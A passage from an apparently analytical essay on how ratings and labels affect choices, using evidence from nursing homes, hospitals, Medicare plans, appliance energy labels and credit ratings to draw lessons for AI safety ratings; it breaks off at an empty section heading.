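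Star ratings may also help most those who were already better at choosing a good nursing home. Cheng (2025), in *Barriers to Choosing High-Quality Healthcare Providers*, estimated the quality of Californian nursing homes from death rates, adjusted for how ill the residents were. Residents of a home one standard deviation better in quality were 2 percentage points less likely to die there within 90 days, a reduction of about a quarter. Yet on average, quality hardly affected which home people chose. It had more effect on the choices of younger and more educated people, native English speakers and people without dementia. After CMS introduced the stars, the effect of quality on choice grew most among people whose choices had already depended more on it.

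Even a 65-year-old graduate without dementia whose first language was English chose as if a nursing home one mile closer were worth an extra 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points of risk of dying within 90 days. This interpretation assumes that the person knew the risks, which few people can have known. It also depends on Cheng's model of which homes would have accepted each resident, because the data don't record refusals.

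Simple star ratings have not solved the presentation problem either. *Web-Based Public Reporting as a Decision-Making Tool for Consumers of Long-Term Care*, a 2023 analysis of American and British websites, concludes that the sites don't help people much in their current form. Users can't judge whether the information is trustworthy, and it doesn't always cover what they care about.

### Being well enough to choose

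New York State has the longest-running heart-surgery ratings. It publishes hospitals' death rates for bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and flags hospitals that do significantly better or worse than the state average. *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004) compared each hospital's monthly number of operations before and after its first flag, using data from 1991 to 1999.

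A hospital flagged for high mortality performed about five fewer bypass operations a month in the following year, a drop of around 10%. The estimates for later years were also negative, but too imprecise to be conclusive. Hospitals flagged for low mortality had no clear increase in patients.

Cutler and colleagues then divided the patients by their predicted risk of dying. Lower-risk operations at the flagged hospitals fell by about 15% in the first year, but higher-risk operations didn't fall. In the terms used above for AI adopters, only the people with low exposure moved. If a bad hospital raises every patient's risk in the same proportion, the higher-risk patients had the most to gain from leaving.

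This is probably because the sickest patients often need surgery at once and have little time to choose a hospital. Research on other hospital ratings has also found an effect among patients who can wait. *What is a star worth to Medicare beneficiaries?* cites a study by Pope in which changes in a hospital's US News ranking shifted its number of non-emergency patients by about 5%.

But patients may not have caused the drop in New York. Surgeons at flagged hospitals may have operated less, or those who did the routine cases may have left. Cutler and colleagues mention two earlier studies in which cardiologists and insurers did not use such reports when referring patients or signing contracts. However, *Quality report cards, selection of cardiac surgeons, and racial disparities* (2005) compared the choice of surgeon in 1991, before the state published its reports on surgeons, and in 1992. After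 publication, reported quality directly influenced the choice, and a surgeon's experience and price mattered less. So at least some patients or their doctors seem to have used the reports.

Cutler and colleagues had data only from New York, so they could not tell whether the missing patients had surgery at another hospital or no surgery at all. The state also published its figures late, releasing those for 1999 in September 2002. Flagged hospitals tended to improve, so some patients may have avoided a hospital that was no longer so bad.

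In a 2005 study, Werner, Asch and Polsky examined racial gaps in heart surgery after the New York reports. Penn LDI describes Werner as one of the first researchers to recognise that public reporting may worsen racial disparities. This could happen even if no patient read a report, because surgeons worried about their scores might turn away patients they expected to do badly.

### Choosing a health plan

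A large 2013 study by Reid and colleagues seems to show that people respond strongly to Medicare Advantage star ratings. HealthDay reports that it covered 952,352 people joining a plan for the first time in 2011 and 322,699 people changing plans. According to KFF Health News, each extra star was associated with a 9.5-point increase in a newcomer's likelihood of joining a plan. For people changing plans, the increase was 4.4 points, according to AudiologyOnline.

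The link between stars and enrolment was weaker among low-income people, rural residents and the youngest enrollees, and stronger among white people than among other groups. In the Midwest the link was negative, meaning people tended to join plans with fewer stars. Enrolment figures alone don't show why the link was weaker in some groups. A poor rural enrollee may not have seen the stars, or may have seen them and found no good plan to join.

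The study compared plans at a single point in time, so it can't show that the stars attracted the members. A plan with many stars may have a better-known name or a wider choice of doctors. The figures also leave out everyone who stayed in their old plan, and those people are probably the least attentive.

Darden and McCarthy (2015), in *The Star Treatment*, tried to isolate the effect of the stars by comparing plans close to the cut-offs. They found that the 2009 ratings steered people away from poor plans more than towards good ones, and that the 2010 ratings had no significant effect. They present some evidence that the effect didn't last because of how the plans reacted to the ratings. Their results make it doubtful that each star was worth anything like 9.5 points.

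In both New York and the 2009 plan ratings, bad scores drove people away more than good scores attracted them. This pattern did not hold for nursing homes, where five-star homes gained patients and homes just above the one-star cut-off did no better than those just below it.

### Poor information or poor options

People on low incomes respond less to ratings in several of these studies. A clearer rating or a letter could help if they lack information, but it will do little if no good nursing home nearby will take them.

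Konetzka, Grabowski and colleagues (2015) studied how CMS's star ratings affected nursing-home residents who have both Medicare and Medicaid. To qualify for both, people must have very low incomes and, in most states, no more than $2,000 in assets, according to the team's earlier abstract, *Who benefits from public reporting of nursing home quality?* (2014). They are also more likely to be chronically ill. After CMS introduced the stars, the gap in ratings between their homes and other residents' homes grew. Poorer residents benefited mostly because their homes improved their ratings, and much less because they chose different homes. The researchers found signs that local supply was part of the problem, since good homes tend to be close to affluent areas.

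In Cheng's simulations for California, the star ratings cut residents' mortality by 3%. Here too, most of the benefit came from improvements by the homes, and only a small part from changes in where people went. Whether the homes truly improved or learned to score better is a separate question.

Good homes may also refuse poorer residents. Cheng estimates that homes of above-median quality turn away 26% of potential residents, compared with 17% at other homes. Homes are 6.3 percentage points more likely to reject someone on Medicaid, which pays them less than other sources. Because residents often don't pay the bill themselves, their access depends less on their own money than on whether a home will accept Medicaid's rate. Konetzka and colleagues conclude that higher Medicaid payments may be the only long-term solution.

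Local supply matters for health plans too. McIntyre (2022) summarises a study by Park, Werner and Coe of why Black, Hispanic and Asian enrollees are less likely than white enrollees to be in plans with 4 or 4.5 stars. These groups had more plans to choose from on average, but more of those plans had low ratings. The table shows how far each group's enrolment fell short of white people's, before and after the researchers adjusted for the quality of local plans.

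| Group | Shortfall, percentage points | After allowing for local plans |
|---|---|---|
| Black enrollees | 9.1 | 0.5 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander enrollees | 15.9 | 5.0 |
| Hispanic enrollees | 12.7 | −0.6 (slightly more likely than white enrollees) |

These results don't prove that limited supply caused the gaps, but differences in attention explain little of them, except among Asian and Pacific Islander enrollees. The pattern seems to have persisted. Healthcare Dive reports on a study of the 2023 ratings that found plans in more disadvantaged counties tended to have fewer stars. *The Five-Star Skilled Nursing Facility Rating System and Care of Disadvantaged Populations* (2019) found that hospitals were more likely to discharge vulnerable patients to low-rated nursing homes.

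CMS gave everyone in the group the same information in its 2012 letters, but the letters had a much larger effect where people had more good plans to choose from. They raised the share of people who moved to a plan with at least three stars by 7.9 percentage points where nine such plans were available, and by 20.5 points where 47 were.

Differences in available plans don't fully explain why the letter affected white people more than Black people. Everyone in the study had at least one higher-rated plan available, and Howell and colleagues accounted for the number of good plans, but the letter still raised switching by 15.7 points among white people and 10.5 among Black people. The effect was also smaller for people with high expected medical costs, at 9.1 points for the fifth with the highest costs and 16.4 for the fifth with the lowest. Sicker people may have had more to lose by changing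 doctors, which is a good reason to stay and not a sign of inattention. The researchers excluded people on both Medicare and Medicaid, and therefore many of the poorest people.

### The same stars, different care

Poorer people who get into a highly rated plan may still not receive the care its stars suggest. *Association of Medicare Advantage Star Ratings With Racial, Ethnic, and Socioeconomic Disparities* (Meyers, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) used surveys and medical records of 1.6 million enrollees from 2015 and 2016. It recalculated the stars for each contract, the group of plans that CMS rates together, as if the contract served only one kind of member.

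Ratings based on members with both a low income and little schooling would have been half a star lower than ratings based on better-off members of the same contract. Among contracts with 4.5 or 5 stars, the difference was a full star. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.2, so a contract that served its better-off members well often did not do the same for the poorer group. The correlation between ratings for Black members and ratings for white members was 0.4.

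Poorer people were also less likely to be in a highly rated plan to begin with. About 58% of better-off enrollees were in contracts with four or more stars, compared with 34% of those with low income and little schooling. Counting the poor people who have moved to four-star plans would therefore overstate how much their care has improved.

### What carries over to AI

Most Medicare members don't review their plan every year, and chatbot users are probably inattentive too, since someone who already has a chatbot on their phone has little reason to look up its safety score. The 2012 letters suggest that a notice naming the user's own model would affect their choice more than a public leaderboard would. The size of the effect could be quite different, though, because a person can try another chatbot in a minute, while changing a health plan is a yearly decision with paperwork.

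Unequal resources also limit who can act on AI safety ratings, though in different ways. A small clinic may depend on whatever model its software supplier has built in, and a student may only be able to afford a free one. A clearer score would not help either of them much. Konetzka and colleagues found that poorer residents gained mainly when their own nursing homes improved, which suggests that making cheap models safer could help such users more than persuading them to switch.

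Meyers and colleagues' results also likely have a parallel in AI, where an average safety score may not describe every group of users. A model that reliably refuses dangerous requests in English may refuse them less reliably in another language, and its overall score would not show this. Raters would have to publish separate results for each group to reveal such differences.

The local shortages behind much of the inequality in nursing homes and health plans should matter less for AI. People don't have to live within 15 miles of a model to use it, and a developer can usually take on another customer without waiting for an existing one to leave. Prices and national restrictions can still keep people from using a model.

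AI safety ratings differ from hospital ratings mainly in who bears the risk. Patients who choose a bad hospital risk their own lives, yet many still don't respond to ratings. Adopters whose AI model mainly endangers other people have less reason to respond. But large firms have purchasing staff, lawyers and more time than a family that must find a nursing home quickly, so they might respond more strongly than patients do. Some people also look for an AI model that will help them cause harm, which has no parallel among patients choosing a surgeon.

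## How the form of a rating changes choices: energy labels

When CMS added stars to its nursing-home website, patients' choices shifted even though most of the facts behind the stars were already online. Energy labels give clearer evidence of how a rating's form affects choices, because researchers can convert an appliance's electricity use into money and work out which choice would have cost the buyer least. They can then see whether a label moves buyers towards that choice or leads them to pay more for efficiency than they save. Nobody can yet do this for AI safety scores, so the comparisons with AI below are inferences.

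A refrigerator in an American shop may have two energy labels. The compulsory EnergyGuide label gives the refrigerator's yearly electricity use, its estimated running cost and a scale that compares this cost with that of similar models. The voluntary Energy Star label is a simple logo certifying that a model uses much less electricity than the law allows. The European Union instead requires a letter grade, printed above the electricity use from which it is calculated.

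### A certificate or a running cost

Houde (2018), in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, analysed about 137,000 refrigerator purchases at a large US retailer between 2008 and 2011. In April 2008 the Environmental Protection Agency tightened the requirement for its Energy Star logo from 15% to 20% below the legal limit on electricity use. The change removed the logo from 674 of the retailer's models, so shops sold the same refrigerator first with the logo and then without it. Electricity prices also varied between counties, so Houde could test whether buyers considered what a model would cost to run where they lived.

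From these changes in sales, Houde estimated how many buyers relied on local running costs, on the logo or on neither.

| Household income | Running costs | Energy Star logo | Neither | Extra that logo buyers would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 34% | 21% | 45% | $163 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 50% | 10% | 41% | $422 |
| $100,000 or more | 56% | 17% | 27% | $430 |

The buyers weren't asked what they had looked at, and the shares depend on a model that assumes each buyer used only one kind of information. Still, the income pattern resembles the one in health care. Poorer buyers were the most likely to use neither label, but they responded more than richer buyers to rebates on certified models.

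The last column shows what buyers who relied on the logo would pay for it on top of the electricity they expected to save. These sums are large compared with the savings. In 2008 the average certified refrigerator used 68 kilowatt-hours a year less than the average uncertified one, which saved about $8 a year, or less than $140 over the 18 years that Houde assumes a refrigerator lasts. Some buyers may have enjoyed helping the environment, while others may have taken the logo as a sign that the refrigerator was better overall. Adopters could similarly read too much into an AI safety badge, for example by assuming that a model that refuses dangerous requests also protects their data.

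Houde then simulated the same shops without Energy Star, leaving products and prices unchanged. Buyers were about $5 better off in the two lower income groups and $12 better off in the highest. Without the logo, nobody overpaid for it, and some people who had relied on it looked at running costs instead. The gain falls to $3 or less if buyers never overpay for the logo, and the calculation leaves out the benefits of lower pollution. A working paper from E2e, a research group on energy efficiency, also allows manufacturers to change their products. It still finds buyers in every income group better off without Energy Star, with the largest gains for high-income households in areas with expensive electricity.

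A pass/fail badge for AI models could have a similar side effect. A security researcher who would otherwise have compared how often models refuse harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones might look only at the badge. For adopters who would never have read the detailed results, a badge is better than nothing, as long as it measures something relevant to them.

### Paying for a better grade

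Letter grades can also lead people to pay for very small differences. Andor, Gerster and Sommer (2017), in *Consumer Inattention, Heuristic Thinking and the Role of Energy Labels*, had about 5,000 heads of German households choose between pairs of refrigerators. In one pair, an A++ model cost €289 and used 153 kilowatt-hours a year, while an A+ model cost €259 and used 154. Saving one kilowatt-hour a year is worth at most about €4 over the 14 years a refrigerator typically lasts. Of those who saw a basic version of the European label, 66% chose the more expensive model. Another group also saw the yearly running costs, which were €43 for both refrigerators, and 61% of them still chose to pay €30 more for the better grade.

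In a second pair, both refrigerators were rated A+, but one cost €70 more and used 40 kilowatt-hours less a year, which would save about €160 over its lifetime before discounting. The more efficient model was chosen by 71% of people who saw the basic label and 78% of those who saw running costs. When the price and energy differences were the same but the models were rated A+++ and A++, 85% chose the more efficient one without seeing running costs. The saving was proportionally larger in that pair, so the grade may not explain the whole difference.

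People who said they had no idea what electricity cost were 5 percentage points more likely to pay for the nearly worthless A++, and college graduates were 4.5 points less likely. High earners did not differ clearly from the rest. These results fit the idea that people use a grade as a shortcut when working out the answer would take effort.

Adopters may read AI grades in the same way. In the Future of Life Institute's index, OpenAI fell just short of a C+ and led Google DeepMind by a much larger margin, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the same grade. Adopters who look only at the letters would notice that OpenAI missed a C+, but not that it scored higher than Google DeepMind.

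Newell and Siikamäki (2013), in *Nudging Energy Efficiency Behavior*, compared grades with other label designs. They randomly assigned 1,214 US homeowners to one of 12 labels and had them choose between water heaters several times. They also asked each person to choose between a hypothetical $1,000 in a month and a larger sum in a year, and used the answers to work out that person's discount rate, the yearly rate at which the person marks down future money. They could then estimate how much more people would pay for a heater to save one dollar of running costs, valued in today's money. Someone who wanted only the lowest total cost would pay exactly $1.

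| Label | Using each person's own discount rate | Using a 5% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly running cost only | $0.80 | $0.56 |
| Full EnergyGuide label | $1.04 | $0.70 |
| EnergyGuide plus Energy Star | $1.50 | $1.23 |
| Running cost plus a European-style grade | $1.69 | $1.19 |

Showing the running cost alone produced most of the effect on people's choices. Adding the EnergyGuide design and its scale of similar models made almost no difference, but adding the energy use did. The logo and the letter grade led people to choose models much more efficient than those that would minimise their total cost at their own discount rates, but only a little more efficient than those that would do so at 5%. The exact size of this excess is less certain, because Resources' *Can Product Labels Nudge Energy Efficient Behavior*, which summarises a revised version of the study, puts it at about 35% for both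 labels, not 50% and 69%.

Homeowners who saw only kilowatt-hours chose as if electricity cost 11.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, given their own discount rates, which was close to the actual average price of 11.5 cents. But they had years of electricity bills to go by. An adopter who reads that an agent follows hidden instructions in 2% of attacks has no similar experience for turning that figure into an expected loss. FAR.AI's leaderboard gives dollar figures, but these measure what an attacker would have to spend, not what an adopter could lose.

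Newell and Siikamäki also tested labels that showed carbon emissions. These labels increased what the average person would pay for efficiency, but the estimates imply that they reduced it for about 15% of people. Newell and Siikamäki suggest that political division over the environment may be one reason. An AI index that gives credit for endorsing a statement on superintelligence could put off some adopters in the same way, even if they care about the other things it measures.

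### Costs that fit the buyer

The running cost on an EnergyGuide label is based on national averages, which can be far from what a household pays. A typical mid-sized room air conditioner costs about $28 a year to run in Washington State and $316 in Florida. Davis and Metcalf (2014), in *Does Better Information Lead to Better Choices?*, tested whether local figures would help. Their 2,440 participants each made three hypothetical choices between air conditioners. Half saw the national figures and half saw figures for their own state, on labels that otherwise looked the same.

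The state labels reduced the lifetime cost of the air conditioners people chose, including the purchase price, by an average of $10.12. The saving was about $7 in states where air conditioners are cheap to run and $23 in states where they are expensive to run. Average efficiency hardly changed, because people chose less efficient models where running costs were low and more efficient ones where they were high.

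This is close to the sorting problem for AI, because an efficient air conditioner saves its owner more when running costs are high, much as a safer model prevents more harm when the adopter has high exposure. A safety label adapted to the adopter's use, with one result for drafting letters and another for handling prescriptions, might move the clinics to the safer model and let some letter-writers choose the cheaper one. However, the owner of an air conditioner pays the electricity bill, while the adopter of an AI model would need a reason to care about the harm.

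People seem unlikely to make such adjustments themselves. The national label states that costs depend on local prices and use, but neither local prices nor use had a statistically significant effect on the efficiency chosen by those who saw it. Only a fifth of all participants knew how their state's electricity price compared with the national average. Those who saw state labels made better choices because the running cost shown in large type was right for them, though only 17% of them realised that it used state prices.

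Sales data suggest that certified products can also be most popular where they save less money. Davis and Metcalf found that Energy Star models' share of central air conditioner sales was highest in the Northeast and upper Midwest, although air conditioning costs the most to run in the South. Income may partly explain this, since fewer northern households have air conditioning and those that buy it tend to be richer. Political views may also play a role.

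All these experiments used imaginary purchases, and people may pay more attention to a label in a survey than in a shop. In *Are Consumers Poorly Informed about Fuel Economy?*, Allcott and Knittel (2017) followed actual car buyers. They approached customers at seven Ford dealerships and recruited others online. A randomly chosen group saw what fuel would cost for the cars they were considering, based on their own mileage and expected fuel price. To make the amounts vivid, the researchers compared them with other purchases, such as tickets to Hawaii.

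Months later, Allcott and Knittel asked what people had bought, getting final samples of 375 buyers from the dealerships and 1,489 from the online survey. The information had no statistically significant effect on the average fuel economy of the cars bought in either sample. The 90% confidence intervals rule out an increase of more than 1.08 miles per gallon at the dealerships and 0.29 online. Online participants had leaned slightly more towards the more economical car right after seeing the figures, but this did not show up in what they bought.

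Lack of understanding probably doesn't explain the result, at least online, where everyone had to answer a question about the information correctly before continuing. The shoppers may have known enough already, since new cars in the United States carry fuel-economy labels, or they may have forgotten the figures by the time they bought. Only 22% of dealership customers who completed the first survey answered the second, although the rate was similar with and without the information. The information could still have helped drivers choose cars that suited them better without changing the average, which is the kind of gain Davis and Metcalf found.

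The car study gives reason not to rely on surveys in which people say they would pay for a safer AI model. Houde's sales data show that a simple logo can affect real purchases, but accurate, personal information may still have little effect when buyers care more about something else.

### When every product gets a good grade

The old European refrigerator scale had seven grades, from D up to A+++. Andor and colleagues explain that the EU banned new refrigerators below A+ in July 2012. That left only three grades in use, and even the least efficient new refrigerator was rated A+, which sounds excellent. Many models were only just inside their grade because manufacturers had designed them to reach the cut-off.

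In March 2021 the EU went back to an A to G scale for refrigerators and several other products. It made the new A so demanding that hardly any model qualified at first, which left room for later improvements. A refrigerator that had been rated A+++ could now be rated C, though it used no more electricity than before.

The Future of Life Institute's index has the opposite problem, since no company scores above C+. The companies are still spread over five letter grades, but three of them share an F.

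It isn't clear how buyers will respond to a scale on which no company does well. Houde cites a 2014 study by Alberini, Filippini and Bareit of cars in Switzerland, where they are graded from A to G. Only cars with an A sold at a higher price, which suggests that buyers treated an A as a certificate. If adopters treat AI grades the same way, an index without an A may not affect their choices. Others may pick the company with the highest grade, whether that grade is a C+ or an A. The absolute grade is more useful to someone deciding whether to use AI for a task at all.

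Tests of model behaviour are more likely to end up with most models scoring near the top, as happened with products under the old European label. Most of the models in the January 2026 safety report already did well at refusing openly harmful instructions, so a rating based only on such refusals would soon stop distinguishing between them. Raters can switch to harder tests, but a model's score may then fall even though the model hasn't changed. A buyer whose contract requires a score of 90 would need to specify the version of the test.

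### When someone else pays the bill

In a rented home, the landlord often buys the refrigerator and the tenant pays for the electricity, which economists call a split incentive. A landlord who understands the label may still choose the cheaper, less efficient model. Newell and Siikamäki cite a 2010 paper by Davis which found that renters were 1 to 10 percentage points less likely than homeowners to have Energy Star appliances. They also cite a Californian study in which owner-occupied homes were 12 to 20% more likely than rented ones to have insulation. Both studies adjusted for differences in the homes, their occupants and their neighbourhoods.

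Several label studies were designed to avoid this problem. Houde included only homeowners, as did Newell and Siikamäki. Davis and Metcalf chose room air conditioners partly because most households install their own. These results therefore don't show how well labels work on buyers who don't pay the running costs.

Many deployers are in a similar position to landlords. A shop that puts a chatbot on its website chooses the model and pays for it, but a customer who acts on the chatbot's bad advice bears the loss.

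The shop has a harder time earning anything from a safer model than a landlord does from an efficient home. The shop's customers may not know which model they are talking to, and may never find out that it misled them. A tenant, by contrast, can look at the refrigerator before signing a lease and gets a regular electricity bill, so the landlord may be able to charge a little more.

In other ways, a deployer has better reasons than a landlord to choose well. A harmful chatbot can drive away a firm's customers and lead to lawsuits, while landlords don't get sued over inefficient refrigerators. A deployer can also add filters or have staff check the model's answers, but a landlord can't do much about an old refrigerator except replace it.

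A model can also harm people who never dealt with the deployer, such as the victim of a fraudster who used the chatbot, whereas a tenant has at least some say in which home to rent. The EU's ban on refrigerators rated below A+ protected tenants even when their landlords ignored the label. A minimum safety standard for AI models could similarly protect people who have no part in choosing the model.

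## When rules act on the score: credit ratings

The EU's ban on refrigerators below A+ depends on a grade. Many bond market rules also depend on grades, but private companies award those grades.

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. A credit rating is a rating company's opinion of how likely the borrower is to repay it. S&P and Fitch give grades from AAA down to D and divide most of them into steps called notches, such as BBB+, BBB and BBB−. Moody's, the third large rater, writes Aaa for AAA and Baa for BBB. Investors call bonds rated BBB− or higher "investment grade" and the rest "high-yield", "speculative grade" or "junk".

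### How grades got into rules and contracts

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, recognises certain rating companies, and many rules have referred to their ratings. *Rating-Based Investment Practices and Bond Market Segmentation* (Chen, Lookman and colleagues, 2014) gives several examples. Brokers had to discount the bonds they counted towards their capital by an amount that depended on the ratings. Insurers had to keep junk bonds below 20% of their assets. The raters disagreed about 68% of bonds, so the rules also had to specify which rating counted, and many used the middle one.

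Ratings are convenient for this purpose because they use a standard scale, are easy to understand and cover a wide range of bonds (Becker and Ivashina, 2015, *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market*).

One notch in a bond's rating can make a large difference to how much capital a life insurer must hold. Capital is the insurer's own money, which absorbs losses, and riskier investments require more of it. US states coordinate these requirements through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which until 2021 sorted bonds into six categories by rating. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the basic capital charges before the 2021 reform.

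| Rating | Capital required per $100 of bonds |
|---|---|
| AAA to A− | $0.39 |
| BBB+ to BBB− | $1.26 |
| BB+ to BB− | $4.46 |
| B+ to B− | $9.70 |
| CCC+ to CCC− | $22.31 |
| CC and below | $30.00 |

A one-notch drop from BBB− to BB+ multiplied the charge by 3.5, while a six-notch drop from AAA to A− left it unchanged.

Private contracts refer to ratings too. Investors who use a fund manager often limit what the manager may buy, and a limit based on ratings is easy to write down and check. Many also compare the manager's results with an index, a standard list of bonds. The bank Lehman Brothers estimated that investors were using its indexes as the benchmark for $6.1 trillion at the end of 2006. According to Chen and colleagues, managers sometimes apply a stricter limit than the law requires, to avoid lawsuits or to keep relations with clients simple.

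### From a threshold to a borrower's costs

Suppose a rating agency lowers a company's bonds from BBB− to BB+. Funds limited to investment grade can't buy any more and may have to sell what they hold. Insurers can keep the bonds but need more capital. The company must find buyers who are free to hold junk bonds, and if there are too few, it has to offer a higher yield (a buyer's yearly return). This can happen even if no investor believes the company has become riskier.

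In the earlier example of models A and B, an adopter chose the safer model A if v × g > Δp − Δu, where v is the value it places on safety and g is the safety gap. If a rule imposes a penalty F on anyone who uses B because its score is below a threshold, the condition becomes

v × g + F > Δp − Δu.

If A's higher price outweighs its extra usefulness by $200, a $201 penalty for using B is enough to make an adopter who doesn't care about safety choose A. The penalty is the same whether B misses the threshold by one point or by thirty.

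This effect on bonds is hard to measure because borrowers with low ratings are usually riskier and would pay more anyway. Researchers therefore look for cases in which a rating's official standing changed but the borrower did not.

In February 2003, the SEC recognised a fourth rating company, Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS), for use in its rules. Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, found that yields then moved in the direction implied by the DBRS rating. Each notch by which DBRS rated a company higher was associated with a fall of 0.39 percentage points in its cost of borrowing. On a debt of $100 million, that would save $390,000 a year.

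The effect came from companies that DBRS rated higher than the other raters did. This fits the insurance rules, which counted the lower of two ratings or the middle of three. A third rating could therefore move a bond into a category that was cheaper for insurers to hold, but not into a more expensive one. However, official recognition may also have made investors trust DBRS more, so the rules may not explain the whole effect.

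An index provider's definition of investment grade can move bond prices without any change in the law. Since October 2003, Lehman's indexes had classified a bond by the lower of its Moody's and S&P ratings. In January 2005 the bank announced that from July it would use the middle rating of Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Chen and colleagues studied 57 bonds that the new rule moved from high-yield to investment grade, although their ratings and legal status had not changed. When the rule was announced, their yields fell by 0.21 percentage points more than expected, and by the date it took effect the extra fall had reached 0.64 points, about the gap in yield between BBB− and BB+ bonds. Insurers and investment-grade funds bought more of the bonds than usual. Even bonds too small to enter the index gained, so funds that copy the index can't account for all of the effect.

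The split between groups of investors also affects how much companies borrow and invest. Chernenko and Sunderam (2012) matched firms just below the investment-grade line with similar firms just above it in *The Real Consequences of Market Segmentation*. When more money flowed into high-yield mutual funds, the firms below the line borrowed and invested more relative to their matches. The effect was strongest among firms likely to have trouble raising money.

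Chernenko and Sunderam found no similar effect at other rating boundaries. A grade boundary probably matters most when many investors have to act on it. No comparable group of buyers has to leave an AI company when its Future of Life Institute grade drops below C+.

### Better ratings for the same borrowers

In April and May 2010 Moody's raised the ratings of thousands of American local governments by up to three notches, although its opinion of their credit had not changed. It did so by moving municipal bonds, which towns, school districts and other public bodies issue, onto the scale it used for companies and countries. That scale measured the loss that investors should expect. The old municipal scale had measured how likely a borrower was to need extraordinary help from a higher level of government to avoid default. Some bonds already had the right grade for the new scale, so their ratings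 did not change and researchers could use them for comparison.

*Credit Ratings and the Cost of Municipal Financing* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen, 2018) concludes that ratings matter to investors and borrowers even apart from regulation. Houben's 2019 Digest summary of the paper reports that upgraded bonds rose in price when their ratings changed, and that yields fell most on the bonds with the largest upgrades. Private individuals, who are not subject to capital rules, hold much of the municipal bond market. The study found only limited evidence that regulated buyers drove the changes in price and yield.

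In a 2015 draft of *The Economic Effects of Public Financing*, Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira found that upgraded local governments increased their borrowing by about 22% more than the others over three years. The yields on their new bonds also fell by about 0.4 percentage points more, which saves $18,000 a year on an average issue of $4.5 million. S&P's ratings of the two groups showed no such difference, which supports the view that the upgraded governments had not simply become safer.

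Adelino and colleagues estimate that local government employment also grew about 6% more in the upgraded places in the year of the change, and private employment about 3% more. These effects are large, given that the upgraded places' ratings rose by an average of only half a notch more than the comparison group's. In the version published in 2017, they estimate that each extra dollar of spending added $1.90 to local income, and that each job cost $20,000 a year.

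Researchers disagree about why investors reacted. *Are investors fixated on credit ratings?* argues that investors had little to learn from the new grades, because Moody's had discussed the purpose of the change as early as 2002 and published its conversion method before applying it. On this view, they responded to the letters out of habit. Funds' own investment limits may also have played a part. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, noted that some municipal funds bought only AAA bonds and could now choose from many more.

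*The Impact of Rating Recalibration on Municipal Bond Yield Spreads* (2017) found that yields on Aaa, Aa and A municipal bonds rose by about 0.15 percentage points relative to risk-free yields. This seems to contradict the finding that borrowing became cheaper, but the paper compared rating categories over time, and the upgrade changed which bonds were in each category. A bond that moves from A to Aa takes its higher yield with it, so the Aa average can rise even if that bond's yield has fallen. The comparison of upgraded and other borrowers is therefore better evidence of what an upgrade does.

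Companies also respond to ratings. *Managing for Ratings* found that firms upgraded by a change in rating criteria borrowed more relative to their share capital, paid lower yields and invested more. More debt can make a firm riskier, so an upgrade that reflects no real improvement may make the rating less accurate.

The 2010 upgrade weakens the case that ratings are powerful only because of rules. It also suggests that an AI rater could change which models people adopt just by changing its scale. If the Future of Life Institute graded companies against each other and gave the best one an A, some buyers might move to that company even though its models and practices hadn't changed.

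### The riskiest bonds in a grade

A rule that treats every bond in a rating category alike gives investors a reason to buy the riskiest ones. Suppose two bonds are both rated A, but the first pays 4% a year and the second pays 5%. If an insurer must hold the same capital against each, it earns more from the second. Investors may be demanding the extra percentage point because they think the second bond is more likely to default. Accounting rules add to the second bond's appeal, since insurers can generally count the promised yield as income for as long as the bond doesn't default.

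Becker and Ivashina looked for this behaviour in bond holdings from 2004 to 2010. They compared insurers with mutual funds and pension funds, which did not face these capital rules. Before the financial crisis, insurers preferred safer categories, as the rules encouraged them to. But within investment grade, they preferred bonds with higher yields. According to a 2012 draft of the study, insurers' share of the three groups' combined holdings was 63% for the lowest-yielding quarter of these bonds and 86% for the highest-yielding quarter.

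Those figures combine two categories with different capital charges. In their summary, Becker and Ivashina also give figures for bonds rated A or better, which all carried the same charge. Insurers' share again rose, from 72% in the quarter of bonds with the lowest yields to 88% in the quarter with the highest.

The high-yielding bonds were riskier. Becker and Ivashina measured risk by the price of credit default swaps, contracts that insure against a borrower's default. In the top category, 6% of the bonds most expensive to insure dropped to a lower category within three months, compared with 1% of those cheapest to insure.

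The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for how hard bonds were to sell, which insurers might mind less because they hold bonds for a long time. It also disappeared in the second half of 2007 and returned two years later, which a lasting difference between insurers and other investors would not explain. Insurers with little capital to spare chose riskier bonds more often, which suggests that the rules played a part. Among listed insurers, those with better corporate governance did so less, so managers' incentives probably mattered as well.

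Insurers later did something similar with collateralised loan obligations, which are claims on the payments from a pool of company loans, sold in slices of differing risk. *Insurance companies and the growth of corporate loans securitization* (2022) reports that insurers' holdings grew almost ninefold in a decade, to $125 billion in 2019. They preferred slices rated Aa, A or Baa to the safest ones.

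In 2021 the insurance commissioners replaced the six categories with twenty, which should reduce the problem. The charge per $100 fell from $0.39 to $0.16 for AAA bonds and rose to $1.02 for A− bonds. Gschossmann and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Weinlich, which found that insurers then chose fewer high-yielding bonds within categories of publicly rated bonds.

But insurers whose charges rose most under the new rules bought more bonds with private ratings, which are less open to outside scrutiny. Privately rated bonds made up roughly 5% of the industry's bonds at the end of 2020 and 10.4% four years later. Gschossmann and colleagues compared bonds issued by the same company in the same quarter and found that those with private ratings had capital charges about 1.9 percentage points lower. Yet among bonds with the same rating, the privately rated ones paid about 0.95 percentage points more,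 which suggests that investors saw more risk in them. Part of that difference could also compensate investors for holding bonds that are harder to sell.

The reform made the affected insurers' portfolios safer as measured by their reported ratings, but correcting for the generous private ratings removes about half of the improvement. Finer grades thus left less room for risk within each category, but they also made a favourable rating more valuable. Borrowers also usually pay for their own ratings and can look for a lenient rater.

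An AI rule with a single threshold would encourage the same behaviour. If a government required its contractors to use models with at least 65 points in EuroSafeAI's index, enough for a B, a contractor with no other interest in safety would look for the cheapest or most capable model that qualified. The rule would keep out models below 65 points, but it would give contractors no reason to choose a model with 80 points over one with 65.

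### One error in many portfolios

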